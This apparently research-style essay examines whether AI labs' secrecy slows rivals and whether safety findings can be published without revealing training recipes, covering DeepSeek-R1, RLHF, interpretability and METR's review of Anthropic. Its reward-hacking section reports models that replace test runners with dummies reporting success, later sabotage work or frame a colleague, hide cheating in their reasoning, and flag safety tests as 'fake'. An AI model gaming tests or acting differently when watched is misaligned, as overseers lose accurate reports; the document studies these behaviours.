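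*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, gives better evidence on quality. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling did the work, and the team published it after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August. They took their code and most of their settings from Grover, the openly released fake-news model. For data, they followed links from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes, then removed Wikipedia pages, near-duplicates and very short documents. They tried to contact the GPT-2 team but could not find out whether OpenAI had filtered its data the same way. Even so, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets. Google provided the computing, which was worth about $50,000.

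The Munich student's 200 hours equal five working weeks and include learning the tools from scratch. With OpenAI's code and data, both groups could have skipped some of the work, but they would still have needed the chips. The missing files therefore probably delayed them by weeks rather than months. Grover also shows that another developer's openness can undo a lab's secrecy. GPT-2 is a poor guide to current models, though, because it was cheap to train and OpenAI had published its design. A follower today may have to work out the architecture and also reproduce a large reinforcement learning programme.

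### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1. A forum post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but says it had not completely caught up. The post's evidence comes from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code for unusual tasks.

OpenAI gave some clues when it launched o1, but it had not said how it rewarded the model, what data it started from or what order the training steps came in. DeepSeek already had one important piece, a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem and trains the model to favor the better ones.

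DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes what the company had to find out for itself. It first applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The model learned to reason at length, but its writing was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek then began again with a few thousand readable examples, and alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. It also tried grading each step of the reasoning separately and searching through many partial solutions, as game-playing programs do, but neither approach worked. Had OpenAI published a full account of o1, DeepSeek might have avoided failures like these.

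DeepSeek might not have finished R1 much sooner without the secrecy, however. It released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks before R1, so an earlier R1 would have needed an unfinished or weaker base model. A follower also needs time to train a model once it knows the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an illustrative length for a new training run. For either reason, secrecy explains little of the four months. A lack of compute did not stop DeepSeek either, since Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

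The time OpenAI gained through secrecy should arguably be counted from before the launch of o1. According to Pachocki, OpenAI had convincing results by mid-2023, more than a year before anyone outside could try o1. If OpenAI had published then, other labs could have started with weaker base models and moved to better ones as they arrived. Secrecy therefore probably gained OpenAI much more time before the launch than after it, though the company also needed some of that period to turn an experiment into a product. People who cite R1 as proof that secrecy is useless overlook those months. Their argument is stronger for methods that a lab has already demonstrated.

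Catching up took longer in other cases. According to the WeirdML post, the first open model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-4. SemiAnalysis had published GPT-4's reported architecture and size a year before Llama's release, so a lack of these details probably didn't hold Meta back. Outside language models, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release despite limited public information, according to Epoch AI.

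### Methods against compute

Followers trail frontier labs by only a few months despite having much less compute, which suggests that the labs have few valuable secrets. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI* makes this argument and adds that open-weight developers also have worse data. But the secrets could be valuable and spread quickly, for example through hiring or distillation. In either case, withholding papers would gain the labs little time. Better security would help only in the second case, where there are valuable secrets to protect.

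In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much a developer's own methods matter. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, to training compute, release period and developer. If some developers got better scores than others from the same compute in the same period, they called the advantage "secret sauce".

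This advantage explained 14–18% of the differences between all the models. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute used by the top models in the data grew about 5,000-fold, far more than any gain in efficiency. Multiplying compute by ten raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a secret that doubled training efficiency would raise a model's share of correct answers from 50% to about 56%.

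The estimate covers more than withheld methods, since a developer's advantage may also come from good data, skilled engineers or close attention to the benchmark. Microsoft had the most efficient models in the regression, about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. This may reflect the size of the models Microsoft builds more than how well it keeps secrets. The regression could also understate secrecy at the frontier, because a lab needs private engineering knowledge to run a huge training job at all. Closed labs rarely publish their training compute, so the figures for many of the most important models can only be estimates.

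Methods matter more to a follower that wants to match an old result with less compute. The fall in the compute needed to do this is known as catch-up algorithmic progress. Mertens and colleagues found that, in about two years, the compute needed for a fixed, fairly low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. These gains also reflect public research, better data and training on stronger models' answers, so they can't all be credited to leaked secrets. The difference between the two figures suggests that a few unusual small models can change the result a great deal.

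*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a much lower estimate of progress in the core learning algorithm. It estimates that training efficiency has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the adoption of a well-tuned Transformer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold over roughly 20 months, but their figure also includes improvements in data and post-training. A follower whose methods were six months out of date would need about 1.14 times the compute of an up-to-date rival at the lower rate, and about 1.8 times at the higher rate. Both differences are small compared with the compute gap between companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

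Followers can also rediscover many methods with little compute. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. He concluded that even very strict limits on compute alone would probably not slow such progress dramatically. Epoch AI notes that layer normalisation, one of the best-known techniques, already showed its benefits on the much smaller networks of 2016. But Barnett could study only disclosed methods, and the compute needed for the more demanding ones doubled every year. A method whose benefits appear only in very large training runs will probably stay secret longest, because few followers have enough compute to run the experiment that reveals it.

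MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They could probably run fewer experiments if leading labs' knowledge reached them quickly and completely, so secrecy may be increasing the compute they need. They would still need some experiments to adapt methods to their own models and to find their own improvements.

### A model of the delay

A simple model can compare an embargo with permanent secrecy. Suppose that a withheld method is equally likely to reach followers in any month, by whatever route, and takes *m* months on average to do so. The chance that it is still secret after *t* months is e^(−*t*/*m*). If the lab never publishes, followers wait *m* months on average. If it publishes after *d* months, the wait ends then at the latest, and adding up the chance of secrecy over those *d* months gives an average delay of

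*m*(1 − e^(−*d*/*m*)).

| Average time before the method gets out | Delay from a 6-month embargo | Delay from a 12-month embargo | Delay if the lab never publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 6 months | 3.8 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 12 months | 4.7 | 7.6 | 12 |
| 24 months | 5.3 | 9.4 | 24 |

For methods that would become known quickly anyway, an embargo provides most of the delay that permanent secrecy would, and other researchers eventually get to read the paper. The choice matters much more for methods that would stay secret for a long time. If such methods stay secret for 24 months on average, a lab that publishes after six months gives up more than three-quarters of the possible delay.

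In practice, methods spread at varying rates. A method probably spreads slowest while nobody outside the lab knows that it works, and faster once the lab releases a product that uses it, as OpenAI did with o1. Parts of a recipe also spread at different speeds, as the GPT-4 leak showed. A close rival may also find a method before a weaker one does.

The formula also assumes that the follower lacks only knowledge. If it cannot use the method for the first *r* months because it is waiting for chips or a better base model, secrecy during those months does not delay it, and an embargo longer than *r* delays it by only *m*(e^(−*r*/*m*) − e^(−*d*/*m*)) on average. With *m* at 6 and *r* at 4, a six-month embargo delays the follower by 0.9 months instead of 3.8, and permanent secrecy delays it by 3.1 instead of 6. DeepSeek was arguably in this position in the autumn of 2024, since V3 was not ready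 until December. The length of the delay also doesn't measure how much the method is worth, and a year's delay to something that saves 2% of training compute hardly matters.

### Evidence that would separate secrecy from compute

Researchers could estimate how much time withholding buys by comparing how soon followers adopted Google DeepMind's generative AI methods before and after it tightened its publication rules, reportedly with a six-month embargo. They would need the dates when DeepMind finished each method and when a follower first used it. Disclosing those dates for older methods would now help competitors little. The comparison would be imperfect because DeepMind holds back the papers it considers strategic, and followers may have wanted the methods in those papers most.

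A lab could run a better test by randomly assigning embargo lengths to papers its reviewers consider equally sensitive. If followers adopted the methods with three-month embargoes sooner than those with nine-month ones, the difference would be due to the embargo rather than to compute. A lab that believes in its embargo may be reluctant to shorten it for an experiment, but it would learn whether the policy was worth the harm to its researchers' careers.

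Leaks are an easier source of evidence, because they put an idea into circulation on a known date. The leak about Astra's looping is a recent example. If several other labs soon released large models that loop, their developers could say whether they had started work on them before or after the leak.

Researchers can measure a method's value by training similar models with and without it. Epoch AI has done this with a small version of GPT-2, calculating how much more compute a model would need to reach the same error without each technique. Such tests don't measure how long a method stays secret, and tests on a small model may not detect benefits that appear only at scale. Researchers who have moved from a leading lab to a follower could provide some evidence of how long secrets last by saying, without details, how much of what they knew was new to their colleagues, though their confidentiality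 agreements may forbid even that.

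## Whether alignment results can be separated from the capability methods behind them

A lab gains little time by withholding a capability method if its own safety papers reveal it. Selective publication therefore fails when a safety method itself makes models more useful or cheaper to train, because publishing it directly helps labs that are trying to catch up. It also fails when the evidence for a finding depends on training details the lab keeps secret, because outsiders cannot tell whether the finding is right. Redacting more of a paper reveals less about the lab's methods but makes the findings harder to check.

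### From human feedback to ChatGPT

RLHF is the best-known safety method with a commercial use. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and estimates the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as

e^(*r*(A)) / (e^(*r*(A)) + e^(*r*(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that chance is 73%. The lab then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers with high scores.

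Paul Christiano had written about training AI on human feedback since 2015, and he began working on it at OpenAI after joining in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people to judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He also thought researchers had to get this basic version working before they could study how it fails. In June 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. An early attempt with language models that year looked unpromising. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019 and a much better one, on summarising text, in 2020.

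In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback, the default model for its customers. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Fine-tuning the largest version took under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, that November.

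The link from the 2017 work to InstructGPT is strong, because one company developed the same method step by step. RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT's success is less clear. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post from early 2023, Christiano argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT drew attention because it was a free, convenient chatbot and most people had not noticed how good the underlying models had become. One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion in extra investment in capabilities.

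The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two earlier OpenAI models. According to commenters on the post, OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and highly rated outputs, and trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic later pointed to Bing's chatbot, which was apparently trained without full RLHF and which the critic considered "economically unviable", but that account of its training was another reader's guess.

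The two were closer to agreement on the size of the effect. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be right if it meant 2–5% of all AI investment, broadly defined. He guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic thought this money hastened advanced AI several times more than most AI investment did, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. These are guesses, and Christiano was partly judging his own work.

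They were also mostly arguing about a product, ChatGPT. The critic claimed that when it appeared, no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, had built its own RLHF pipeline. This is a little too strong, since DeepMind had used RLHF in an experimental chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022. Still, the method had been public for five years, and other companies rushed to build chatbots only after ChatGPT's release, so the papers alone probably helped rivals much less than the product did.

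### Other safety work with capability uses

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Next, an AI replaces people in comparing pairs of answers for harmlessness, and reinforcement learning continues as in RLHF. Replacing paid human judges saves time and money whatever the developer wants to teach the model. In 2023, Anthropic listed its reduced need for human feedback among the early signs of AI speeding up AI research. The capability benefit is clear, but training one model on another's judgments is an obvious way to save money, and other labs would probably have tried it soon.

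In the same document, Anthropic hoped to make AI safer by rewarding models for steps that people can follow and justify, instead of for the final result. It thought this might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. OpenAI tested a similar idea that May in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems. OpenAI trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right, then had each choose the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, against 72.4% for the model trained on final answers. OpenAI presented rewarding steps as a safety method that also improved performance.

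OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model 16 months after publishing its method for grading individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek tried grading steps for R1, could not make it work, and rewarded correct final answers instead, which is the kind of training Anthropic had hoped to move away from. So a follower did not need OpenAI's published method to build a reasoning model, and may have wasted time on it. The staff are a better link to OpenAI's reasoning models than the paper is, since Hunter Lightman, its lead author, went on to help develop them.

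Anthropic's research on induction heads, published in March 2022, was meant to explain models, not improve them. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. In December 2022 a Stanford-led team drew on this finding for H3, a network layer that replaces most attention with an operation that needs less computation on long texts. The team turned the behaviour into a small test, found that existing substitutes for attention did badly on it, and designed H3 to pass. Attention has nonetheless remained the standard design.

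| Safety work | Later capability use | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, 2017 | InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022 | Strong for the method; disputed for ChatGPT's success |
| Induction heads, March 2022 | H3 and similar layers | Clear, with a modest effect so far |
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | Cheaper training with AI judges | Strong, though others would probably have found it |
| Step-by-step verification, May 2023 | Reasoning models, 2024 | Weak for the method; stronger for the staff |

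Redaction would not have helped with RLHF or Constitutional AI, where one procedure brings both the safety benefit and the commercial one.

### Is useful alignment work still safety research?

Anthropic has defended RLHF for reasons beyond the later safety techniques that built on it. The company argued that more honest and corrigible systems (ones that accept correction) can help with alignment research. It also thought that developers would have a reason to invest more in safety if alignment work made models more valuable.

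There are good reasons to call RLHF safety research, but a rival can use a published method whatever it is called. Because RLHF makes models more valuable, it also gives developers an incentive to build more powerful ones.

Christiano defended work on RLHF by arguing that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be small. He also thought that withholding RLHF would have been unwise even if it slowed progress, because people would have taken longer to realize what models could do, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they did. He compared withholding it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones.

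Another commenter argued that Christiano's safety work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if someone else would have done it eventually, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right that this is a false dilemma. If RLHF sped up AI by days or weeks, years of safety research that depended on it were probably worth the speedup. But if ChatGPT permanently intensified the race between companies, an estimate in weeks leaves out the main harm.

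Many newer safety papers are much less useful to rivals because the labs leave out details of how they trained their models. Three of Anthropic's papers show how much outsiders can still check.

### Features inside Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Anthropic looked for readable concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. It trained a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds the model's internal activity *x* from a few "features" in a very large set. Training minimises

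‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ* ‖*dᵢ*‖,

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activity, *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *dᵢ* is its direction. The term weighted by λ penalises active features, so most stay switched off at any moment. Each feature then tends to stand for something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in computer code or flattery.

Anthropic disclosed the formula, the value of λ and the sizes of its three sets of features, which were about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. It also reported a failure, since about 65% of the features in the largest set never became active in a large sample of text. It withheld Claude's weights, width and number of layers, and said only that the layer it studied was in the middle of the model.

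Outsiders could repeat the method without the details missing from Anthropic's paper. A separate team had already done something similar on small open models in 2023. Within weeks of the paper, OpenAI described 16 million features for GPT-4 and released its code and autoencoders for GPT-2. That summer Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Wider use also exposed the method's limits. In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a much simpler tool was better at spotting harmful requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

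Outsiders still cannot check statements about Claude 3 Sonnet in particular, such as how strongly a feature for deception affects its answers. Anthropic convincingly demonstrated one feature out of millions by letting the public talk for a day to a version with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The chatbot kept bringing up the bridge.

### Misalignment from cheating in training

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can become misaligned in other ways. Such cheating, called reward hacking, includes making the program that tests the model's code stop early and report that everything passed.

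The team told the model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and later misbehaved on unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users.

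Anthropic disclosed the order of the steps, the cheats, the prompts, the six tests of misalignment, and how it mixed the invented documents with ordinary text. It also described three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. It withheld the coding tasks, the rest of its post-training and Claude's weights. The tasks are the most serious omission, because the finding matters mainly for what it shows about how a frontier lab really trains its models.

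In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), three researchers at AISI, set out to repeat Anthropic's work with public materials because they could not tell whether the result held for other models. They generated about 70,000 invented documents, trained open models on them, and then ran reinforcement learning on public programming problems that they had made vulnerable to three cheats. They used two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and two of Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developer publishes its full training process and saved copies of the model from each stage, so they could start from an Olmo model that had not yet been through post-training. They therefore did not need Anthropic's training recipe, but they did rely on another developer having published its own.

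The models usually learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. When models learned about the cheats only from documents, both Olmo models cheated and neither GPT-OSS model did. The most misaligned run in that group averaged 12.8% across the six tests, but nearly all of that came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The same Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in a control run where cheating was impossible. In another experiment, which used both the documents and descriptions of the cheats in the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned than before.

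Anthropic had found that training on the documents did not cause misalignment by itself. Golechha and colleagues found that it did in two of their four models, so reading about cheating may account for some of the harm that cheating seemed to cause. They also tried inoculation prompting on the smaller Olmo model, and the highest misalignment on two tests came from runs that used it. This is weak evidence against the remedy, because it comes from one set of runs with a setting that they later suspected of reducing misalignment. But a lab that wants to copy the remedy should test it on its own models first.

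The replication also produced a new finding that a model's written reasoning more often failed to mention that it was cheating when the team penalised the model more heavily for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The team compared only a few runs and did not claim to have established the cause. If the pattern holds, it matters to anyone who relies on a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on many kinds of coding task without telling them about the cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to pass without solving anything by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests,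 except for one that Kimi sometimes failed, as it had before training. The models were not immune to misalignment, because the two researchers had also shown that fine-tuning either one on insecure code makes it misaligned.

| Study | Models | How the model learned to cheat | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic | Claude | Invented documents or prompts, then production coding tasks | Strong and consistent |
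| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | The same steps with public coding tasks | Inconsistent; 2–15% on average in the runs they highlighted |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | Reinforcement learning alone, on varied tasks | About zero |

OpenAI had tested its own models before Anthropic's paper appeared. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to cheat scored 0% on its main test of misalignment. In GPT-4o, however, a feature that OpenAI associates with a "toxic persona" became more active, which only someone with access to the model's internal activity could have noticed.

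Results from two open testbeds suggest that the choice of model matters. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, training on some cheats made GPT-OSS models more likely to use new ones whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. *Countdown-Code* describes a number game in which a model can pass the automatic check without solving the problem. In its experiments, a model could learn to cheat when as little as 1% of its fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task.

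The disagreement with Anthropic could come from the model, the invented documents, the coding tasks or the reinforcement learning settings. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic keeps the tasks and the weights secret. Anthropic could narrow down the cause by training Claude on the tasks that Golechha and colleagues released. If the misalignment appeared again, the cause would probably lie in Claude or the rest of its training. If it did not, Anthropic's own tasks would be a more likely cause. The company could publish either result without revealing its own tasks.

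If the tasks turned out to have made the model misaligned, though, Anthropic would have a harder decision. Other labs would need to know what about the tasks caused this, and Anthropic might be unable to explain it without revealing how it trains Claude.

The replicators also withheld some material. AISI's team did not release its training code, which depended on internal systems, but published its settings, data and a step-by-step guide. Yudelson and Ivanov share the full code for their tasks only on request. Neither group sells a model, so a gap in a safety paper does not always mean that a company is protecting its business.

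### Reading what a model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to detect concepts that are active inside a model but absent from its text. Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, *h*. Anthropic's researchers measured how a tiny change to *h* at one layer alters the list at the final layer, for the current token and every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 pieces of text:

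*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(chosen layer).

Multiplying *h* by *J* and applying the model's usual last step for choosing a token gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. High-scoring tokens are those the activity would tend to make the model write, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" component with the "Rugby" one, Claude answered "Rugby".

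The method may help catch deception, or a model that behaves well only because it detects a test. In some safety evaluations, tokens such as "fake" and "fictional" scored highly, and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before.

Anthropic published the full formula, named the Claude models it had used and pointed readers to results for open models, but kept Claude's weights private. The researchers also renumbered Claude's layers from 0 to 100 so that readers could treat the numbers as percentages. As a side effect, this hides how many layers there are.

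Anthropic sent an advance draft to outside experts and published their responses, including the first replication, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, did the replication with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They used 25 short passages, while Anthropic had used 1,000. The computation needed rises in proportion to the number of passages, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that ten work almost as well as 1,000. Nanda wrote that a coding agent given the paper did the job "pretty well", though he recommended checking its work. A rough version for a much larger Qwen model took about an hour on eight high-end chips.

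Nanda considered the core claims confirmed, but some of the individual results were weaker:

| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept changes what the model reports | Weak but positive |
| The model holds a concept active when told to | Moderate |
| Concepts appear across languages | Held up |
| Swapping an intermediate step changes the final answer | Worked, but swapping the answer itself worked better |
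| Planning ahead in poetry | Failed |
| Intermediate results in arithmetic | Failed |

The experiment on Qwen does not show that the model works through intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. If it identifies the country first, then in the layers before it reaches the answer, replacing "France" inside the model should change the answer more effectively than replacing "Paris". Anthropic saw this in Claude, but in Qwen replacing the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspected that his questions were too easy, and that the failures on poetry and arithmetic might come from his team's mistakes or from Qwen being a weaker model.

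Better open models would help to settle this, since outsiders need to run the method on a model that can do harder tasks, but don't need to know how Anthropic trained Claude. Nanda was impressed enough to want the method for checking Google's Gemini models. A competitor had learned something useful for safety from Anthropic, without learning from the method how to train a model like Claude.

However, the same paper includes a new training technique. Anthropic trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, although Anthropic had not trained that behaviour directly. The researchers called the technique a general-purpose way to shape a model's internal thoughts and so its behaviour. A rival could presumably try it to teach careful programming, or anything else a model can describe. A reviewer who treated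 the whole paper as interpretability research might miss this possibility.

### Can outsiders check the claim without the recipe?

A safety result is more likely to stand on its own if researchers can check it on another model without the lab's recipe. Claims in the same paper may differ on this, so reviewers should assess each one.

| Claim | Can outsiders check it on another model? | What the check requires |
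|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders find readable features in large models | Yes, and several groups have | The weights of any large model |
| Anthropic's 2026 method detects concepts a model has not written | Yes, and it mostly held up | The weights of a model, preferably a strong one |
| Claude sometimes registers that a safety test is fake | No | Claude's weights, or supervised access to them |
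| Cheating in training can cause broader misalignment | Yes, but the results conflict | An open model and public training tasks |
| This happens in Anthropic's production training | No | Anthropic's tasks and post-training methods |

Labs can publish methods for finding features and for detecting unwritten concepts without revealing their training recipes. They can also let outsiders check claims about a particular model by giving them controlled access to it, because inspecting the weights does not require knowing the learning rate or seeing the training tasks. Claims about a lab's own training process are much harder to separate from the recipe, and they are the claims other developers most need to check before changing their own training.

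Anthropic's misalignment result may be true of Claude even if it fails to replicate on Kimi. But after such a failure, a developer should not assume that the finding, or the remedy, applies to its own models. Success on another model can also mislead, because a method that finds clear features in Gemma may miss the features that matter most in Claude. An outside check therefore supports the method more than it supports any particular claim about Claude.

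### When AI agents do the safety research

AI agents already do some of the work of safety research. Golechha and colleagues relied heavily on Claude. Yudelson and Ivanov searched for misalignment with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI tests another through simulated conversations. Anthropic also gave its new detection method to an automated agent that investigates models, and Nanda judged that the method helped the agent somewhat more than sparse autoencoders did.

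An agent that can repair an alignment failure, for example by adjusting a model's training until it stops cheating, can probably also adjust training to raise the model's benchmark scores. Publishing the agent's full design would therefore help competing labs with much more than safety. But other researchers can test a repair without the agent that found it, so the lab can publish the repair, the tests, and the model's behaviour before and after, and keep the agent private.

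Outsiders would still need to know how many repairs the agent tried. If it tried 200 repairs that do nothing, each with a 5% chance of passing the lab's tests by luck, about ten would pass. If the lab published only those ten, they would all look like successes. Repeating the tests on those ten independently with another model, with the same chance of a lucky pass, would leave fewer than one on average.

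The number of failed attempts would also help outsiders judge how capable the agent is, as with OpenAI's mathematical proofs. The lab could disclose this number, how much people helped, and what the agent cost to run without publishing the agent's code.

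## What outsiders can check when the key evidence is redacted

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released figures on how fast they are improving their own models, a much more sensitive subject than an agent's failed repairs. Anthropic let METR study its records and publish a conclusion, but redacted most of the supporting evidence. OpenAI published scores from its own tests on private data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

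METR wanted to find out how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If models help to build better models, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

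The records covered much of how Anthropic develops its models. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, they included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, compute by area, headcount, forecasts for a future model, and spending on AI agents. The two Anthropic researchers whom METR considered best informed on the subject met often with METR's staff. Anthropic refused a few requests that it thought too sensitive.

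Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to. It could therefore check whether Anthropic's records agreed with each other and with what staff told it, but not whether the models' actual performance matched the records.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that it could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. These terms gave Anthropic more control than those it announced in October for METR's embedded staff, which allow only narrowly defined redactions. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but cut a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

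### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

The main published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in the following 12 months as it would have made in about 23 months at the old pace. The confidence interval gives a range of 18 to 34 months.

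The interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that METR also varied its assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have accelerated.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical document on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
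| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2; it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training runs finished between July and October. Outsiders cannot test any of them. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and no other change in the rate. Public data therefore provide the weakest evidence for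 a lasting acceleration.

The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards (both figures are invented), a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and 13 points would have been normal, the ratio falls to about 1.5. METR mentions an unusually slow baseline as a reason its estimate might be too high. It got 1.4 when it used all developers' models, which raises a similar doubt, though it also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Outsiders can help examine this because much of the evidence about other developers is public.

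METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence that readers cannot see. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which on the simplest reading means that without AI's help the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one instead of double. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

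In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR gave these estimates very little weight. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it, and the idea may turn out to be wrong.

### What Anthropic cut

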